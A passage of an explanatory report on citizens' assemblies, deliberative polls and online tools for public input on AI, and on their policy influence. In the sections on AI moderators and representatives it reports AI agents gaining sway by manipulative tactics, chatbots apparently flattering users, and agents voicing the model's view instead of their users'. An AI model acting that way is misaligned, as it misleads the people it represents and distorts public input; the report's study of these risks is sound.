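A later survey would also need a control group, or its results could be misleading. In the invented hospital example, participants rose from 5.0 to 6.2 and the control group from 5.1 to 5.5. Suppose that six months later the participants are still at 6.2, but the control group has reached 6.3 because hospitals have started to use the system and it works. Both groups have now risen by 1.2, so the measured effect is zero. The participants have kept their new opinion, but everyone else has since reached it too. The effect would also be zero if the control group had stayed at 5.5 and the participants had fallen back to 5.4, but in that case the participants would have lost most of their gain.

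This is a practical problem for forums on AI because news also affects what people think. Norwegians rated their knowledge of AI higher in 2023 than in 2021, probably because ChatGPT was in the news, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has probably changed more minds than any forum. Organisers who want to know which changes of opinion last should survey both groups again after perhaps one, six and twelve months. They should also repeat the knowledge questions, since someone who remembers the reasons for an opinion is better able to revise it when the facts change.

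### No deliberative poll on losing control of AI

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists the forums with Meta and other companies, and a Taiwanese poll on using AI to protect the integrity of information. The lab lists other polls elsewhere, on AI in schools and internet governance. None of the titles mentions extinction or loss of human control, and there is no sign that anyone else has held a deliberative poll on either. The closest is the 2025 discussion of AI agents, where people considered whether a human should approve an agent's actions, though this concerns control over actions on the scale of a bank transfer.

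In the existing polls, support rose mostly for proposals with a safeguard that people could understand and trust, such as deleting a chat history. Researchers disagree about whether any safeguard would hold against a system more capable than its makers, so deliberating about losing control of advanced AI might not make people more favourable to it. Participants might conclude that the danger is remote and stop worrying, or they might learn that the experts have no agreed solution and worry more. The average might also stay the same while individuals move in both directions, so poll organisers should publish a measure of opinion mixing next to the averages.

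The survey would need separate questions about facts and values. In one weekend, a participant could raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 5% and also decide that a 5% risk is worth taking for the medical benefits. If the only question were whether she supported developing advanced AI, those two changes could cancel out in her answer. The survey should also include questions about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, how much risk she would accept and for what benefits, and whether she can say why the experts disagree. The control group should answer the same questions.

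## Reaching people who did not take part

About 3,300 people took part in the six deliberative polls on AI described above, but policy on advanced AI depends on what many millions believe. Organisers can try to reach the rest by sending them a forum's reasons, inviting thousands of people to take part online, or using AI to moderate, summarise or even speak for people. The simplest method, sending voters a one-page statement, has the best evidence behind it. Online tools gather many opinions but seldom make participants consider the other side, and using AI to speak for people is still experimental.

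The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if deliberation changed the members' minds, many people outside the forum will disagree with the result and won't feel that it represents them. Supporters reply that the members' final opinions show what everyone would think under good conditions. That may be useful to a minister, but it doesn't help a voter who never heard the arguments and still holds her old opinion.

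### One page for every voter

Oregon lets citizens put proposed laws to a vote. In 2010 it began testing the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which 20 to 24 randomly selected residents spend three to five days questioning experts about one of these proposals, as Scholars Strategy Network describes. The panel then writes a one-page statement, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it mails to every registered voter. In 2012, according to *Empowering citizen deliberation in direct democratic elections* (2016), one panel studied a tax reform and another a plan for private casinos. Most mini-publics advise officials or show what informed citizens think, but the Review aims to influence the electorate directly, as its researchers explained on an LSE blog.

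To test whether readers learn anything, researchers gave different texts to Oregon voters who had not yet read the pamphlet, then asked them ten factual questions about the tax reform. Democracy Fund reports that voters learned more from the citizens' statement than from a similar amount of official explanation, or from the arguments that campaigners pay to print in the pamphlet. Slides published by OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy, give results for five statements in Oregon, Colorado and Phoenix, Arizona. Readers answered between 44% and 65% of the questions correctly, compared with between 34% and 50% for control groups, an average gain of about 13 percentage points.

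Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, found little sign that learning depended on whether the facts suited the reader's side, although people with more faith in deliberation learned more. The effect on votes is less certain. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (2018) describes an online experiment in which a statement changed how people intended to vote, but a telephone survey of the electorate gave mixed results.

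Researchers showed people the statement in these experiments, but among Oregon voters generally, only 54% had heard of the Review in 2014, up from 43% in 2010. If a third of voters read a statement and gain 13 points, the average across all voters rises by about four points.

Advanced AI poses a further problem because most decisions about it don't involve a public vote, whereas Oregon's voters had a ballot to fill in and therefore a reason to read. The economist Anthony Downs used the term "rational ignorance" for people's sensible reluctance to study issues on which their single vote will hardly matter. With no vote to prepare for, many people would probably throw away a leaflet from an AI assembly unread. It might do better in the weeks before an election or a referendum on AI rules. Organisers have already taken the Review abroad, and *Assisting voters, improving knowledge* counts 17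 uses in three countries, including a pilot before a Swiss vote on affordable housing in 2020.

The page would also have to explain why specialists disagree about the risk of disaster. That is probably harder than teaching the facts the Oregon quizzes covered, which were about a proposed law.

### Deliberation for everyone

Some advocates think reading about other people's deliberation will never do as much as deliberating. In 2004 Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole United States would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. The plan would have needed a huge number of venues and staff.

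Software could remove much of that cost. Stanford's online platform, which also ran Meta's forums, limits each speaker to 45 seconds at a time, intervenes when someone is abusive, and moves the group through the agenda. The members decide when a topic is finished by voting on whether they have covered the arguments on both sides.

In 2021, 962 Americans used the platform to discuss climate and energy in 104 groups, while a control group of 661 only answered the surveys. Compared with the control group, participants' opinions shifted significantly on 22 of the 27 questions that had divided Democrats and Republicans most sharply, and the parties moved closer together. A year later, participants who considered climate important were more likely than other participants to want Democrats to control Congress, but there was no such link in the control group.

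This is good evidence that software can run a hundred groups at once. It doesn't show that millions of people would take part, and most of those invited to deliberate in Meta's 2023 forum did not. A larger forum would also spread any mistake in its briefing to more people. A second assembly can correct a slanted account of AI risk that 40 people have read, but giving the same account to 40 million would amount to an unintended propaganda campaign.

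### Voting on each other's statements

Polis, an open-source tool, asks much less of people. Participants see short statements, one at a time, and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone, which prevents most quarrels. The software then groups people who voted alike. Here is an invented example:

| | Offices should label text written by AI | AI may sort benefit applications | AI may decide benefit applications |
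|---|---|---|---|
| Aino | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Eero | Agree | Agree | Pass |
| Helmi | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Onni | Agree | Pass | Disagree |

The software turns the votes into numbers, such as 1, 0 and −1, and treats each row as a point in space. Aino and Eero are close together and form one group, and Helmi and Onni form another. The columns then show that the groups disagree about who should decide on benefits but both want labels.

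Finland used a similar tool, Voxit, for a national discussion of AI in public services in September 2025. Sitra, a Finnish public fund that organised the discussion with the technology consultancy Reaktor, reports that 6,429 people cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements. Citizens wrote roughly 170 of the statements. Voxit placed 3,799 people in an "AI-cautious" group and 868 in an "AI-positive" group, and left out the rest because they had voted on too few statements.

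A simple way to look for common ground between two groups is to multiply the share of each group that agrees. The result is high only if both groups agree, even if one is much larger.

| Statement | AI-positive | AI-cautious | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly assess whether AI is useful, so that its errors don't create extra work | 93% | 95% | 0.88 |
| Do not transfer data from public services to private actors | 73% | 93% | 0.68 |
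| Support Finnish and European AI development | 90% | 66% | 0.59 |
| AI may help assess who needs health care if a human makes the final decision | 89% | 52% | 0.46 |

The Finns agreed on a great deal, partly because they didn't have to weigh any drawbacks. Hardly anyone objects to checking that a tool is useful. A statement that included a drawback, such as longer queues while officials check each system, would have shown more about what people were willing to give up.

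The groups also depend on the method used to find them, so a headline could truthfully call Finns either overwhelmingly cautious or evenly split. Voxit classed 81% of the people it could group as cautious. An analyst who applied other methods to the same data classed 38% as optimists, 38% as sceptics and 24% as "critical adopters", who use AI but want strict rules.

The participants were not a random sample either. Sitra invited people through letters, advertising, events and social media, and the two groups contained a relatively high share of people with higher education. More than 1,000 participants voted only once. The moderators also rejected more than two thirds of the roughly 560 statements citizens proposed, often because they repeated others, but also to keep the discussion on public services. Citizens wanted to say more about AI's effects on society and democracy than the organisers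 allowed.

Voting on statements, like answering a poll, is not deliberation. It may be most useful before an assembly meets, to find out which issues people care about and where they differ.

### Global Dialogues and a town hall in Washington

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, puts questions about AI to people around the world in repeated rounds called Global Dialogues. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announces a round on AI agents, which the nonprofit developed with the organisers of the 2025 industry forum. It reports that 31.9% of people in Asia had high trust in AI companies and lower trust in governments, and that Europe showed the reverse. It also suggests that the oversight people want depends on whether their society trusts companies or governments more. These claims are hard to judge because the announcement gives no sample size or breakdown by country,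 and "Asia" covers places as different as Japan and Pakistan. Frequent rounds would still be valuable, because news about AI can make a survey obsolete within a few months.

On 15 July 2025, the city government of Washington, DC, held a public "listening session" using a platform built by researchers at Stanford and MIT (*HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, The Stanford Daily, 2025). Users first consider a question alone. An AI then asks them about their reasons, shows them how other users' opinions are distributed, and writes follow-up questions for the group.

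The city's technology office said the session's main conclusion was that residents want AI to make it easier to deal with the government. This is roughly what one would expect, since the session was meant to improve the government's use of AI. The team also reported that when an AI moderator wrote the consensus statement and the next questions, the groups' final petitions were "overwhelmingly" positive, but people can be pleased with a text that leaves out what they disagreed about.

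### AI as moderator and summariser

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), three researchers from the Washington project, argue that AI should help people deliberate without deciding anything for them. They acknowledge that existing studies show the components of their proposal working in carefully designed settings, but not reliably everywhere.

The most reassuring of the studies they cite gave AI a narrow task. In one, a language model suggested more polite ways to phrase messages in arguments between political opponents. The conversations improved, and people's opinions on the issue did not shift. In another, by Enríquez, people became less extreme after an AI asked them to explain their own position and gave them no new information.

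AI summaries are riskier. The best-known system, the Habermas Machine, collects people's written opinions and drafts a group statement, which it revises after they criticise it. In a large British study, participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Enríquez and colleagues also cite research in which AI summaries systematically under-represented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions. In a discussion of existential risk, the minority view may be the most important part. If three in ten specialists fear a catastrophe, it is dangerous to summarise the discussion as "experts were broadly confident".

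### AI as a representative

An AI representative speaks for someone who is absent. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study from Google DeepMind, tested one such system with 746 Americans. Each person tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities:

- an AI agent interviewed them and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents;
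- they joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves;
- a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

People were most satisfied when they took part themselves (7.6 out of 10), followed by the agent (6.9) and the single AI (6.1). Anthis and colleagues emphasise that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person. That figure matches only one of their three measures of satisfaction. The same calculation gives lower figures for the other two (effects in standard deviations):

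| Measure | Agent, compared with single AI | Taking part, compared with single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after each process | +0.26 | +0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | +0.33 | +0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | +0.08 | +0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | +0.25 | +0.30 | 82% |

The experiment included no discussion between people, so it cannot show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When asked which they would prefer, participants split evenly between agents and a discussion with other people.

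In another experiment, which used simulated people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions to see what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget was to the one the agent's person wanted by adding up the differences, halving the total and subtracting the result from 100. For example, if someone wants to split the budget 40, 30, 20 and 10% among four priorities but each gets 25%, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their total is 20, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

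Agents gained influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or name exact figures, and when they spoke later. How analytical they were made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four other models, and those on Mistral Large had the least. Anyone who learned these tactics or could afford a better model would thus have more influence than other people. In the study with real people, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

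Agents may also agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues first asked them to write rules for swarms of AI agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face. The agents agreed at the earliest possible point in all 1,000 discussions, so the researchers switched the topic to budgets to create some conflict.

On the public website *HABERMOLT*, AI agents interview their users, store what they learn, and then join discussions, write opinions and rank proposed statements, often without the user knowing. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found that opinions the agents wrote on their own resembled each other more than opinions written after an interview on the specific topic (0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical in meaning). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic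 interviews, but it suggests that the agents were partly giving the language model's view instead of their users'.

Users can correct what an agent has said for them, but only 8 of 91 did. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked, so a politician who counted those opinions as public support could not tell whether the users actually held them.

### Who would join a forum run by AI?

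In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 German adults in February 2025 to imagine forums in which either a person or an AI did a particular job, such as summarising the discussion or checking facts. Each respondent read six randomly assigned descriptions, three with a human and three with an AI. When an AI did the job, people were less interested in taking part, by 0.30 points, and expected a worse discussion, by 0.29 points. These effects are small (about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations). People objected to AI summaries and sorting of arguments, which researchers consider promising, but not to AI fact-checking.

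The people who saw the most risk in AI were put off most, which matters more than the average gap. The gap in interest widened by 0.13 points for each extra point on the researchers' index of perceived AI risk. It was therefore about 0.56 points for someone two points above the average on that index, and only 0.04 for someone two points below. A forum on AI that advertised an AI moderator would tend to lose the people most worried about AI. Worried people were overrepresented among the volunteers in the imaginary town described earlier, but organisers could not count on the two distortions cancelling out. The forums were hypothetical, and people might mind an AI moderator less after trying one, but they have to decide whether to attend before then.

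### Comparing a chatbot with a deliberative poll

A chatbot that moderates discussions or provides information may also change people's minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging whether this influence is acceptable by checking whether opinions move in the same direction as they did in deliberative polls on the same questions. The method does not require anyone to decide which opinion is right.

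Researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one a topic from four earlier polls, which covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbots. Three quarters discussed their assigned topic with one of six AI models from 2025, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked to a model about travel. About 44% of those who discussed their assigned topic said the conversation had changed their views.

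Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the chats too, and the link was unlikely to be due to chance. The link did not appear in the travel group, so merely using a chatbot did not cause it. The six models had very similar effects. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chats did not. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear. A simpler explanation is that people at a deliberative poll have to listen to someone from the other party.

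The benchmark is useful for flagging possible problems, but a good score is weak evidence that a model influences people well, because a model could move people in the same direction as a poll by flattery or by giving false reasons. Half of the 12 topics come from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and one of the six models was Meta's. The standard for judging AI companies' influence therefore depends partly on an agenda that an AI company helped to set. None of the 65 proposals concerns losing control of AI, and Hewitt and colleagues also warn that polls on AI go out of date quickly.

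### Should an AI host a debate about AI?

An AI that can change opinions in ten minutes is a questionable host for any debate, and especially for one about AI, because its maker has a financial interest in the outcome. Participants may not notice a bias. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people considered a chatbot that agreed with them unbiased and one that disagreed biased, although the two were equally slanted. A group discussing whether AI systems stay within the limits people set for them should also not have to begin by assuming that its AI moderator does.

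Enríquez and colleagues propose several safeguards. People should check any text an AI writes for them, see several options instead of one, and get AI help only if they switch it on. Developers should publish the code and judge a system by the quality of the discussion rather than user satisfaction. AI should also stay out of formal decisions. These safeguards would help, but some require effort that people may not make. For example, 83 *HABERMOLT* users never corrected anything. Publishing the platform's code also does not reveal how a company trained the language model behind it.

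The objection is much weaker for jobs that involve no argument. A program that keeps a speaking queue has little chance to persuade anyone. Translation lets in people the forum would otherwise exclude, though someone should check the translations. For a forum on advanced AI, humans should write the briefing, question the experts and approve the final summary. Organisers who also want AI moderators could assign groups at random to human moderators or to models from competing companies, and publish each set of results separately. If the groups with AI moderators consistently ended up less worried about AI than those with human moderators, nobody should treat their conclusions as the public's.

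## Whether public forums influence policy and company decisions

Citizens' forums have occasionally changed national policy, most famously on abortion in Ireland, but their documented effects on AI are small. The clearest examples are the British government's standards for AI in schools and one principle in the rules for Anthropic's chatbot. No government seems to have passed a law on advanced AI because a citizens' assembly asked for it. Few AI forums had a commitment from anyone with power to act on the results.

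### What counts as influence

Decision-makers cite a forum's recommendation when they mention it, answer it when they say whether they accept it and why, and adopt it when they carry it out. The recommendation is decisive if they would have acted later or not at all without the forum. Citing or answering a recommendation does not change policy, although an answer gives people reasons they can challenge.

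Organisers like to report how many recommendations a government adopted because that is easy to count, but the count doesn't show how much the assembly influenced the government. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations and a ministry adopts 12, of which it had already planned seven and a new European law required three more. The organisers could truthfully report that the ministry adopted 60% of the recommendations, although the assembly added only two of them, or 10%, to the ministry's plans. The assembly may also have helped to save one of the seven planned measures from opponents who wanted to drop it, but the count wouldn't show that either.

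To show that a forum was decisive, researchers need to know what officials intended beforehand, which dated drafts and interviews can help establish. The evidence is most convincing when a government reverses its position soon after a forum, for the reasons the forum gave, and little else has changed. Such cases are rare because governments usually call a forum on a subject already in the news.

### Abortion, climate and GM crops

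In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge. Its first task was to consider the Eighth Amendment, which had banned abortion in almost all cases since 1983. In April 2017 a majority voted to replace the ban with a clause letting parliament legislate, and 64% wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then examined the assembly's report. Its members were divided, voting 14 to 6 on 13 December 2017 while settling their conclusions (Oireachtas, 2017). In May 2018, 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum, and abortion on request became legal up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

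The assembly probably affected the timing and content of the new law more than whether the ban would end. Polls had shown majority support for some reform for years, and campaigners had pressed for it since 2012, when a woman died after a hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. But few politicians had publicly supported abortion on request before the assembly did. The government added a three-day waiting period that the assembly had not asked for. In June 2026, parliament was still considering a bill to abolish the waiting period, according to the Oireachtas' *Parliamentary Debates* (2026).

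Assessments of how much France's climate convention influenced policy differ depending on who makes them. President Emmanuel Macron set up the convention after the Yellow Vest protests and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". In June 2020 its 150 citizens made 149 proposals, and Macron accepted all but three. *What a genuine citizens' assembly needs* (2026), an article on the Northern Irish politics blog Slugger O'Toole, estimates that the government implemented roughly 58% in full or in part. When the citizens met again in early 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

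Much of the gap comes from counting proposals that were implemented only "in part". For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. This counts as partial implementation, although many of the routes they wanted to end were left out. In the 58% figure, a minor change to a label also counts as much as a ban on flights.

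In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Organisers held hundreds of local meetings and received about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in the country. Because respondents had chosen to take part, their answers did not measure national opinion, but small groups of people recruited separately were also uneasy about GM crops.

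Ministers responded in March 2004 that there was no scientific case for a complete ban, and they approved one type of GM maize with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it weeks later because the conditions made it unprofitable. Opponents of GM crops therefore got the outcome they wanted, although the government had rejected their view. Field trial results published after the debate probably influenced ministers more than the debate did. They showed that two other GM crops harmed wildlife.

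| | Ireland (abortion) | France (climate) | Britain (GM crops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Parliament | The president | The government |
| Promise made beforehand | A parliamentary committee would examine the report | The president would pass on the proposals | Ministers would reply |
| What followed | Referendum and new law | Many measures, often weaker than proposed | No ban, but no commercial planting either |

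### Why some forums were heeded

Ireland's assembly had a mandate from parliament, a set procedure for handling its report, and a question that the country could settle by itself. Britain could not impose a blanket ban on GM crops, because European law required it to decide on each crop individually and to have scientific grounds for any refusal. A forum on advanced AI could easily have the same problem, since Ireland, for example, could not halt a dangerous training run at a data centre in Texas even if its citizens voted to.

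A duty to respond helps, mainly by stopping a government from quietly ignoring a report. It doesn't guarantee influence on policy, since British ministers did respond. Timing matters too, and the British debate ended before the most relevant evidence came out.

A leader's support can greatly advance a forum's proposals. Slugger O'Toole compares the French convention with Climate Assembly UK, which parliamentary committees commissioned and which had about a tenth of the French budget. By the end of the French convention, up to 78% of the public had heard of it, far more than had heard of the British one. The article attributes the difference to Macron's authority and the extra money. But a leader can also withdraw support, and Macron's government weakened many of the measures.

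Three or four cases are too few to prove any of this. Governments may make the firmest promises on subjects where they already want to act, in which case the promise would be more a sign of that willingness than a cause of success. Even so, citizens and journalists can hold a government to a promise it made in advance.

### Ireland's proposed assembly on AI

In December 2025 a committee of the Irish parliament published 85 recommendations on AI, including one for a citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology "to facilitate inclusive public dialogue and democratic input" (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, 2025). The Dáil, the lower house, took a motion on the committee's report on 26 February 2026 (Oireachtas, 2026).

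The committee repeated the call on 9 June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. He argued in the party's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI would transform every sector of the economy and that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action".

A week later the prime minister, Micheál Martin, answered 20 grouped questions in the Dáil about the national strategy on AI. He proposed a forum in which the government, trade unions and employers would discuss AI at work. Neither he nor any of the other members who spoke mentioned a citizens' assembly. Malcolm Byrne, who chairs the AI committee, spoke about children and social media. Martin did say that the government should seek young people's views on AI, as it did on other subjects.

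At a summit on AI in Dublin in mid-October, Martin still described the forum as something he was about to create. "We're bringing in trade unions and other stakeholders", he said, according to LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced a citizens' assembly.

The proposed forum could reach decisions about retraining or redundancy that employers and unions would then carry out, which an assembly could not do. But it would represent organised interests, so a retired person, a student or a self-employed translator would have no obvious seat. Because its subject would be work, it would also leave out most questions about the risks of advanced AI.

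Ireland's new AI Office opened in the summer of 2026. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reports that its task is to coordinate the European Union's AI rules. The committee did not put the idea on the agenda. The law firm William Fry notes that the committee had welcomed an existing government commitment to have the office running by August. The committee may have kept up the pressure on the government to meet that commitment.

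An Irish assembly on AI would also need time. Both houses of parliament have to pass a resolution to set one up, as Martin explained in Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). Its report then goes to a committee before the government replies. The assembly on drugs finished its meetings in October 2023, and its report came out on 25 January 2024 (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann debate. Questions 8–15*, 2024). In May, the committee had still not begun to examine it (Oireachtas, 2024). Departments were also still drafting their replies to the assembly on biodiversity, whose report the government had welcomed more than a year earlier.

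Parliamentary inquiries can be just as slow. An Australian Senate committee on AI issued its final report in November 2024, and the government replied on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). By then the committee's evidence was more than a year old.

### The UN dialogue and the Citizens' Track

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations. The programme published by eTrade for all allotted two hours of the first day's high-level plenary to governments and one hour to other participants.

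Campaigners had wanted ordinary citizens to take part too. Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, argued that citizens' voices could set the event apart from the many other AI summits. The result was the Citizens' Track, a campaign to connect local and global assemblies on AI with the UN's discussions. In its submission to the UN, Davies asked for several things:

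- the UN's scientific panel should look at gaps in the evidence on public attitudes;
- citizens meeting elsewhere should be able to question experts in Geneva by video;
- the UN should invite assemblies around the world to discuss its themes and report to the next Dialogue in 2027;
- a permanent body should track what happened to the public's suggestions and tell people the result.

Supporters of the Citizens' Track use the term "docking points" for the ways a forum's conclusions can enter official talks, such as a slot on the main agenda or a chance to comment on it beforehand. The idea addresses the weakness of many earlier forums, whose organisers had nobody to hand their report to.

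The campaigners launched the Citizens' Track on 7 July at a roundtable at the Geneva Graduate Institute, according to Connected by Data (2026). Universities and nonprofits organised the roundtable separately from the official proceedings.

The two diplomats who chaired the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence". UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists these as the benefits and wider effects of AI, the divide between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. The last includes a call for "multistakeholder engagement", but none of the four mentions citizens' assemblies or any other public deliberation. Stakeholders at the UN are usually organisations, so governments could fulfil this call without consulting any randomly chosen citizens.

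In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complain that even the organisations that attended had few opportunities to engage directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are more positive about the preparations, in which more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they point out that the UN has no authority to turn the discussions into enforceable commitments, and that the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, stayed away.

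A citizens' assembly linked to the Dialogue would therefore be advising a body that can't make rules, though it could still influence governments that take its conclusions home. In September 2026, the Citizens' Track was holding workshops to design materials for local assemblies. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. If its co-chairs reserve time for those assemblies and publish a reply to them, the campaign will have achieved its first aim. It will take longer to find out whether any government changes its policy as a result.

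### After the Belgian and Swiss assemblies

The Belgian panel first met in early 2024, too late to affect the European Union's main law on AI. Negotiators had agreed on the substance of that law, the AI Act, in December 2023. The panel's nine messages could at most influence how officials applied the law or what they did next. Belgium's presidency of the Council ended in June 2024, about two months after the panel's last weekend. The country also held a general election that month and had no new government until February 2025, so the ministers who had commissioned the messages were soon in no position to pursue them.

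Some later European policies resemble the panel's messages, but the messages were so broad that almost any AI policy would resemble them. Nobody seems to have shown that a particular decision came from the panel.

The Swiss assembly made more specific proposals, which will be easier to trace. But neither the Swiss government nor parliament had commissioned the assembly, so neither had to reply. Its best opportunity to influence policy is a consultation on new AI legislation, which the government has said it will open by the end of 2026. If the draft law includes the federal AI office or the label for human work that the assembly proposed, researchers should check whether officials were already planning that measure before the assembly met.

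Neither case shows as much influence as the small project on AI in British schools, in which students' views apparently led to new standards. The ministry that would write the standards had asked for the students' views. However, the evidence comes from the project's organisers, and an independent study of the ministry's drafts would be more convincing.

### What companies did with public input

A company can act on a forum's advice much faster than a parliament, because it doesn't need to pass a law. It can also ignore the advice without explaining itself to voters.

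The best-documented change was at Anthropic. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans, through Polis, what rules a chatbot should follow. Researchers turned the most popular suggestions into a list of principles, called a "constitution", and used it to train an experimental model. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. The experimental model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

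When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this experiment. The public's input was therefore probably decisive for that principle, but it was one principle among dozens, and Anthropic chose which one to take from the experiment. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

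OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design "democratic inputs to AI", and said from the start that the results would not bind it. The teams tried methods such as video discussions and AI-assisted summaries. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others. Public opinion did affect the document, but through a survey, and it is unclear how much the grants contributed.

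Meta has held the largest forums but gives the vaguest account of their results. On its page about the 2025 forum on AI agents, Meta says that public consultation helps companies understand what people expect and that it hopes the forum can be "a blueprint for continued discussion". Meta does not name a product or policy that it changed as a result.

Meta has done some of what participants in its forums wanted. In 2023 they favoured letting chatbots use past conversations as long as people could see and delete the history. In January 2025 Meta gave its AI assistant a memory that users could delete items from. The forum may have encouraged this, but OpenAI had introduced similar controls for ChatGPT almost a year earlier, so Meta might well have done the same without the forum.

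In December 2025 Meta also began using people's conversations with its AI to choose their adverts, and in most countries they could not opt out. Meta told users about the change, which participants in 2023 would have considered essential. But it does not appear to have held a forum on whether to make the change, although this decision affected its income much more directly than the questions it did put to forums.

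Critics say that such exercises are mainly public relations. In 2020 the sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", and Petit and Oleart accuse public bodies of much the same thing, which they call "citizenwashing". The criticism applies when a company publishes friendly findings from a forum and changes nothing, but it applies less well to Anthropic's experiment, since Anthropic published its methods and acted on a small part of the result.

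A company can want both good publicity and useful advice, so its actions matter more than its motives. Before a forum begins, it could promise to answer every recommendation by a certain date, and then explain publicly why it rejected some. The best test is how it responds to a recommendation that would cost it money. None of these exercises asked the public whether a company should train a more capable system at all, although public advice on that question could cost an AI company the most money.

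### Hearings, laws and elections

Most public opinion reaches policy without a forum. At a hearing, elected politicians question witnesses in public and can write a law afterwards. KSAT reported that in October 2026 the New York City Council heard from AI company employees and others who had recently left those companies. A city cannot control how companies train their models elsewhere, but it can make their disagreements public and decide which systems its own departments buy.

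Local rules can also spread. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) mention in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that the city of Seattle's guidelines influenced Washington state law. They surveyed elected officials of American counties, towns and cities twice, receiving 524 responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%.

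Officials' opinions changed by 18 points in a year, which no citizens' forum can claim to have achieved. Hatz and colleagues can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, but such a widely discussed product probably had more influence than any organised discussion. In the combined results, 52% of officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% did. A forum that briefed local politicians together with citizens might therefore be more useful than one that sent the politicians a report.

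Bills to regulate AI can fail even when the public supports regulation. According to Hatz and colleagues, state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, and 14 became law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take steps to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying. Supporters had published polls showing large majorities for the bill, while a business group published one showing the opposite, because the two sides described the bill differently.

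Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Public concern probably helped keep the issue under discussion, but legislators and experts decided what the law would require.

Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects American policy. In a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed policy changes, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect after accounting for what wealthy people and interest groups wanted. Other researchers replied that middle-income and wealthy Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those proposals, and that the wealthy won only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed. Either way, majority support in a poll is a weak predictor of what will become law.

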